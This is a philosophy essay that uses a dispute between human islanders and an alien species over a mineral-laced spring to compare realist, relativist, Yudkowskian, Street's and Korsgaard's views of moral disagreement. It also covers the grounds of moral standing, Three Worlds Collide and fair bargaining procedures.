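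It is hard to see how the islanders and the Selk could find out which of them is right. An islander who learns that equally careful thinkers reached the opposite conclusion might reasonably become less confident. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) accepts that disagreement may require us to suspend judgment about hard questions such as the death penalty, but finds this unsurprising, since our evidence may be poor and our politics may bias us. That explanation offers some comfort in human disputes, but it doesn't apply to the islanders and the Selk, because neither group is biased or missing evidence.

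Sharon Street makes a related argument in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this also led us to moral facts that exist independently of us. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Realists have offered several replies, but each has to explain why our history led to the truth and the Selk's didn't.

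Gilbert Harman denies that there is any such truth. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he compares right and wrong with motion. A passenger sitting on a train is moving relative to the ground and still relative to the carriage, and it makes no sense to ask whether she is moving absolutely. Harman thinks an act is likewise right or wrong only relative to a moral framework. The part of relativism that matters most for the Selk is the view that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, which *What Is Moral Relativism?* calls normative moral relativism.

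Harman had earlier explained where these frameworks come from in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; Spanish translation, Harman 2015). He thinks morality arises from a tacit agreement, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others will too. Saying that someone morally ought to do something means that they have reasons to do it, and those reasons must come from their actual goals or intentions. He writes this as Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*), which means that, given considerations *C* and motives *M*, person *A* has the best reasons to do *D*.

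This kind of criticism fails if the listener doesn't share the motives. Harman imagines visitors from space who don't care whether humans live or die. We would call them terrible enemies and fight them, but he thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us. When he put a similar case to students, some said that the visitors would be acting wrongly, then took this back when he reminded them that the visitors had no reason not to hurt us. Others insisted that the visitors must have a moral reason, even if they had no selfish one, and Harman concludes that these students aren't relativists.

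Yudkowsky's view is easy to confuse with Harman's. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that "right" refers to a fixed and very complicated standard that includes people's survival, happiness, freedom and much else, along with the arguments that would change the speaker's mind. The speaker's extrapolated values determine which standard the word refers to, but the standard doesn't change when the speaker does. If someone gave Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" would still refer to the same standard.

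*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* illustrates this with an imaginary species, the Pebblesorters, who care above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They can't state their rule, but the correct sizes are prime numbers. A heap of 91 looks plausible until someone notices that 91 is 7 × 13. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, are wrong to call the rejection of 91 merely a fashion, because 91 isn't prime whatever the fashion is. Humans understand which heaps are prime but have no interest in making them, so we don't disagree with the Pebblesorters about heaps.

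On this view, the islanders can say without qualification that leaving the mineral in is right. The Selk are not mistaken about rightness, because they are asking a different question. In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for theories of this general kind with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Two communities use "right" in the same way, to guide action and to criticise each other, but different properties govern how they apply it. Horgan and Timmons think we would say that the communities disagree about what is right, not that they mean different things by the word. Yudkowsky can accept that the islanders and the Selk are in conflict, since they can't both have their way with the spring, but he has to deny that there is a shared question that one of them has got wrong.

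On Street's view, each creature's reasons depend on what follows from its own values, as they do for her coherent eccentrics. So the islanders have reason to keep the mineral, and the Selk have reason to remove it.

Christine Korsgaard thinks that valuing anything commits us to more than this. Her argument in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) runs roughly as follows.

1. When a Selk pursues something because it is good for the Selk, it treats that thing as worth pursuing and expects others to respect this.
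2. It has no special credentials that would justify this attitude. It is simply a creature for whom things can go well or badly.
3. So it must regard such creatures as ends in themselves, meaning that what is good for them matters for their own sake.
4. The islanders are such creatures too, and so are other animals.

If this argument works, a Selk that cares nothing for the islanders has made a mistake after all. Street would reject the first step. A Selk can want pure water without thinking anyone else has a reason to help it get some, just as Fred can want to win a race without thinking the other runners should let him. Korsgaard needs to show that valuing something involves making a claim on others, not just wanting it very much.

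| | Verdict on the spring | What an islander could tell a Selk |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | At least one community is mistaken | One of us is wrong, and I think it's you |
| Harman | Each is right by its own framework | I'll oppose you, but I can't say you ought to stop |
| Yudkowsky | The mineral should stay | Removing it is wrong, though you don't care about that |
| Street | Each has reason to seek its own outcome | I have reason to stop you, and you have reason to go on |
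| Korsgaard | Neither may ignore what is good for the other | You can't treat me as if I didn't matter |

Only the last of these verdicts has much bearing on how the two communities should treat each other. If realism is true and the Selk are wrong about pain, it is still wrong to poison them, because someone with mistaken moral views can be wronged like anyone else. If the Selk have made no mistake, it doesn't follow that the islanders owe them anything. A coherent Caligula makes no mistake either, but that doesn't entitle him to harm anyone. The islanders need some other reason to extend moral standing to the Selk.

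### Caring about the other community

The islanders may already care, since they hate pain and it would be strange to hate it only in humans. Harman explains our concern for animals this way. We have made no agreement with animals, but a plan to avoid cruelty only to people looks arbitrary, so we extend it to animals for the sake of coherence. He adds that coherence competes with habit and with our other desires, which he thinks is why our attitudes towards animals are weak and wavering, and why we use them in ways we would never use people.

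Concern for others doesn't depend on getting anything in return, so it can protect infants, animals and communities with no power. But it doesn't protect beings that nobody still cares about after full reflection.

Concern can also be overbearing. The islanders think the Selk are better off with their pain dulled, so the more they care about the Selk, the more firmly they will insist on keeping the mineral. They would be trying to protect the Selk without counting the Selk's values. To avoid this, the islanders would have to care about whether the Selk can live by their own values, not only about how the Selk feel. Some might. But if the islanders have reflected fully and concluded that only feelings matter, they will still believe they are helping the Selk.

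### Making a deal

The islanders might respect the Selk because they benefit from doing so. Harman uses mutual advantage to explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harming each other. But a strong rule of mutual aid would mainly benefit the poor and weak, so the rich and strong agree only to a weaker one. Harman is trying to explain our morality, not defend it.

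If one side is strong enough, it doesn't even need the rule against harm. Harman imagines a society whose moral agreement contains nothing that counts against slavery, except that it is slightly arbitrary to treat people differently by birth. The owners might have no sufficient reason to change the agreement. But slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to revolt, and this can make it rational for the owners to accept a wider agreement that includes the slaves. This is plausible as history but appalling as an account of what slave owners owe, because they would owe less to slaves whose revolt was bound to fail.

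David Gauthier based a whole moral theory on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that it is rational to be the sort of agent who keeps fair agreements, even when cheating would pay, as long as others can usually tell what sort of agent you are. Suppose two communities agree to share grain. A cheat gets 1 if its partner keeps the deal, and the partner then gets 0. Two keepers get 2/3 each and two cheats get 1/3 each. Let *r* be the proportion of communities that are trustworthy, *p* the chance that two trustworthy communities recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a cheat fools a trustworthy one. Gauthier's condition for it to pay to be trustworthy is then

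*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half of all communities are trustworthy, the trustworthy ones must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a cheat. If only a tenth are trustworthy, they must be more than 11 times as likely. Members of one species can often read each other's faces and check each other's reputations. The islanders and the Selk may find each other much harder to read, so they might fail to cooperate even if both would keep their word.

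Gauthier also says that people may not improve their bargaining position by making others worse off than they would have been on their own. This gives a weak partner some protection against threats. But he accepts that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. The Selk also fall outside it if they have nothing the islanders want and can't hurt them.

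Even when the deal protects a partner, it doesn't give that partner moral standing. If the islanders leave the Selk alone only because the Selk know how to repair boats, that reason disappears once the islanders learn to repair boats themselves.

### Cooperating with strangers no one can reach

Caspar Oesterheld extends cooperation to beings who can never affect us. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), he supposes that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain many distant agents who reason much as we do but have different values. We can't trade or communicate with them, but if they reason as we do, our decision is evidence about theirs.

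Suppose the islanders and a distant civilisation can each choose either a selfish project, worth 10 to themselves and nothing to the other, or a shared project, worth 8 to each of them. Each gets 10 if both choose selfish projects and 16 if both choose shared ones. Let *p* be the probability that the distant civilisation chooses a shared project given that the islanders do, and *q* the probability that it does so given that they don't. The islanders expect 8 + 8*p* from the shared project and 10 + 8*q* from the selfish one, so the shared project is better for them if *p* − *q* is more than ¼.

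The argument depends on whether the islanders should treat their choice as evidence in this way. Their choice doesn't cause the distant civilisation to do anything. Whatever those strangers do, the islanders get 2 more by choosing selfishly, so a causal decision theorist would tell them to choose selfishly. Oesterheld sides with those who think a correlation between decisions can matter even without a causal connection. The islanders would also have to guess what the distant agents value, using only theories about how minds evolve.

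If the argument works, it covers some beings that ordinary bargaining leaves out. The agents we help don't have to be able to help us in return, because one civilisation could benefit a second, which benefits a third, which benefits the first. So a distant community too weak to threaten or reward the islanders might still have its values taken into account. But the argument covers only agents whose decisions can correlate with ours, which excludes infants and deer. They benefit only if some cooperating agent cares about them.

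### A principle that binds both

If Korsgaard is right, the islanders owe the Selk respect even if they neither care about the Selk nor gain anything from them. A realist might say the same for a different reason, if it is a moral fact that every creature that can suffer matters. Weakness would then be no reason to exclude anyone. A Selk whom the islanders mistreated would have a justified complaint, even if every islander was indifferent to it.

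This ground is the only one that gives the Selk standing regardless of the islanders' wishes, but it depends on a philosophical claim that Harman, Street and Yudkowsky all reject. If both communities are ends in themselves, the islanders can't kill the Selk to get their way, but that still doesn't settle what should be in the spring's water. Korsgaard makes this choice harder by denying that we can add up goods across creatures. She thinks whatever is good is good for someone, and a total isn't good for anyone, so the islanders' interests don't outweigh the Selk's just because there are 100 islanders and 20 Selk.

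The table shows whom each ground would cover.

| | Concern | Mutual advantage | A binding principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selk as strong as the islanders | If the islanders care | Yes | Yes |
| Selk with nothing to offer | If the islanders care | No | Yes |
| Infants and deer | If someone cares | Only if a partner cares | On Korsgaard's view, yes |
| Distant agents who reason alike | If the islanders care | Yes, if Oesterheld is right | Yes |

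### *Three Worlds Collide*

In the cases discussed so far, disagreement harms only the communities that disagree. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written partly to illustrate his ideas about metaethics, also includes victims who belong to one of the communities but don't share its values.

A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters have far more children than can survive, and they eat most of them. The children are conscious, don't want to die, and suffer terribly. The Babyeaters see eating their children as the central act of morality, because their ancestors flourished in groups that punished anyone who spared their own young. They pity the humans and encourage them to take up the practice. The other species, the Super Happy People, freed themselves from pain long ago and are horrified that humans let their children suffer, much as the humans are horrified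 by the Babyeaters.

A treaty based on mutual advantage would not protect the children, because they have nothing to offer. The humans and the adult Babyeaters could both gain by promising to trade and not to interfere with each other, but the children would still be eaten. The Babyeaters have reflected carefully and are admirably honest, but if the humans respect them by letting them live by their own values, the humans abandon the children.

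If moral standing rests on concern, the answer is the opposite, because the humans care about the children. Korsgaard's principle leads to the same conclusion, since a Babyeater child is a creature for whom things can go very badly. On either ground, the humans can refuse to let the adults eat conscious children and still care whether the adults suffer or die.

But the Super Happy People can use the same argument against the humans. If a species may intervene when another lets its children suffer, the Super Happy People may intervene to abolish human pain. The humans could reply that a child with a grazed knee can later say whether she is glad of her life, pain included, while a child who has been eaten can't. This is a better reply than saying that human children usually grow up to be glad of their lives, since adult Babyeaters are glad of theirs too. The difference is real, but it doesn't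 help children who die in pain, and the Super Happy People could reasonably ask about them.

A commenter on the chapter *Three Worlds Decide* asks why humans should care about the young of the alien Babyeaters, given that nobody wants to turn lions into vegetarians. Some philosophers do worry about what lions do to their prey. For everyone else, a possible answer is that we can't feed or change all the lions without wrecking the lives of many other animals. If we could do it easily, we would be under pressure to be consistent, either by helping the antelope or by explaining why the Babyeaters' children are different.

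The Super Happy People propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious. Humans would lose the capacity for pain. To be fair to the Babyeaters, the humans and the Super Happy People would also start eating infants of their own that are not yet conscious. This compromise saves the children and gives some weight to every species' values. But most human readers would hate it, and the humans in the story are too weak to refuse it openly.

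All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about fiction, argues that the story undermines its own case against a life of pure pleasure. The Super Happy People have friends, make discoveries and enjoy meeting strangers, so their way of life isn't empty. That may show that humans would be better off after the change, but not that the Super Happy People are entitled to impose it. Similarly, the islanders' confidence that the mineral would be good for the Selk didn't settle whether they were entitled to put it in the Selk's water.

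The humans' position is uncomfortable because they are stronger than the Babyeaters and weaker than the Super Happy People. They could look for a rule that they would accept without knowing which species they belonged to. If only adults choose, they might well agree that each species may raise its children as it likes, but the Babyeaters' children would be very unlikely to accept that rule if they also had a say, since most of them would be eaten. The result depends on who takes part, which is the problem of the extrapolation base again.

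Separation doesn't avoid the problem either. The crew could cut all three species off from each other by blowing up the star where the ships met, but the children would still be eaten. In one of the novella's two endings, humanity accepts the changes. In the other, members of the crew destroy a different star, which keeps the Super Happy People away from the rest of humanity but lets them reach the Babyeaters and save the children. This kills the people near that star who can't escape in time. It also depends on the Super Happy People imposing the kind of changes on the Babyeaters that the crew won't let them impose on humans.

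### Who decides what is fair?

Perhaps the islanders and the Selk could stop trying to agree about pain and look for a fair way to settle the dispute, such as a vote. The 100 islanders would beat the 20 Selk if each individual had a vote, but the two sides would tie if each community had one. The islanders may sincerely think that individuals are what matter, and the Selk that communities are. They could vote on which kind of vote to use, but they would first have to decide whether to count individuals or communities in that vote.

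Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, explores this regress through a dialogue about three people who find a pie in a forest. Yancy thinks that each of them should get a third. Zaire thinks he should get half. Xannon suggests averaging everyone's views about what is fair, which would give Zaire

(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3 = 7/18.

That is more than a third, so Yancy can object that Zaire gains from having an unfair view. If Zaire had claimed the whole pie, he would have received 5/9 of it. Averaging is also a view about fairness, and Yancy doesn't share it. A reader points out that Zaire might also claim a share for his dog, or divide himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and then merge again.

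Yudkowsky explains in the comments that he wanted to distinguish the object level, where people argue about the pie, from the meta level, where they argue about how to settle such arguments. He was also looking for "bedrock", a point where the regress stops. In *The Meaning of Right* he discusses a similar case, in which one of three people is a psychopath who demands the whole pie. He says the fair division is a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks. Politics and game theory may help the three settle the dispute without violence, but he denies that this would be agreement on values.

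People sometimes find it easier to agree on a method before they know what it will produce. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would be happy with an AI that had the other's figure built in, or a figure halfway between. But both could accept an AI that works out the answer from the evidence, because they are asking the same question and each expects the evidence to support their own figure. If Yudkowsky's account of the word "right" is correct, the Selk and the islanders have no such question in common. They have also reflected so thoroughly that each can predict who will win under any procedure they might choose. They would have had to agree on a method before they reflected, and people who haven't yet reflected might choose a bad one.

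A shared idea of justice might stop the regress. A comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, treats justice as the rules that people can agree on for dealing with one another. The commenter thinks humans are psychologically similar enough to find such rules, but concedes that there may be no justice between humans and aliens.

The two communities could still draw lots, but someone has to set the odds. Suppose getting its way about the spring is worth 10 to each community. If they fight, the islanders have a 90% chance of winning, and the fighting does each side 3 units of harm. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 to the islanders and 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2 to the Selk. If the islanders care only about the spring and the harm from fighting, they will reject any lottery that gives them less than a 60% chance, including an even one. With equal weights, the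 Nash bargaining solution gives the islanders a 90% chance. This spares both sides the harm of a war, but leaves the Selk with the same 10% chance of getting pure water that they would have had by fighting.

The islanders could offer an even lottery anyway because they think it is fair. They would give up a 40-point advantage for the sake of the Selk's standing, which is more than mutual advantage could require. But an even lottery is the islanders' idea of fairness. The Selk might find it obscene to let chance decide whether they will ever again feel pain properly, and prefer to fight and lose.
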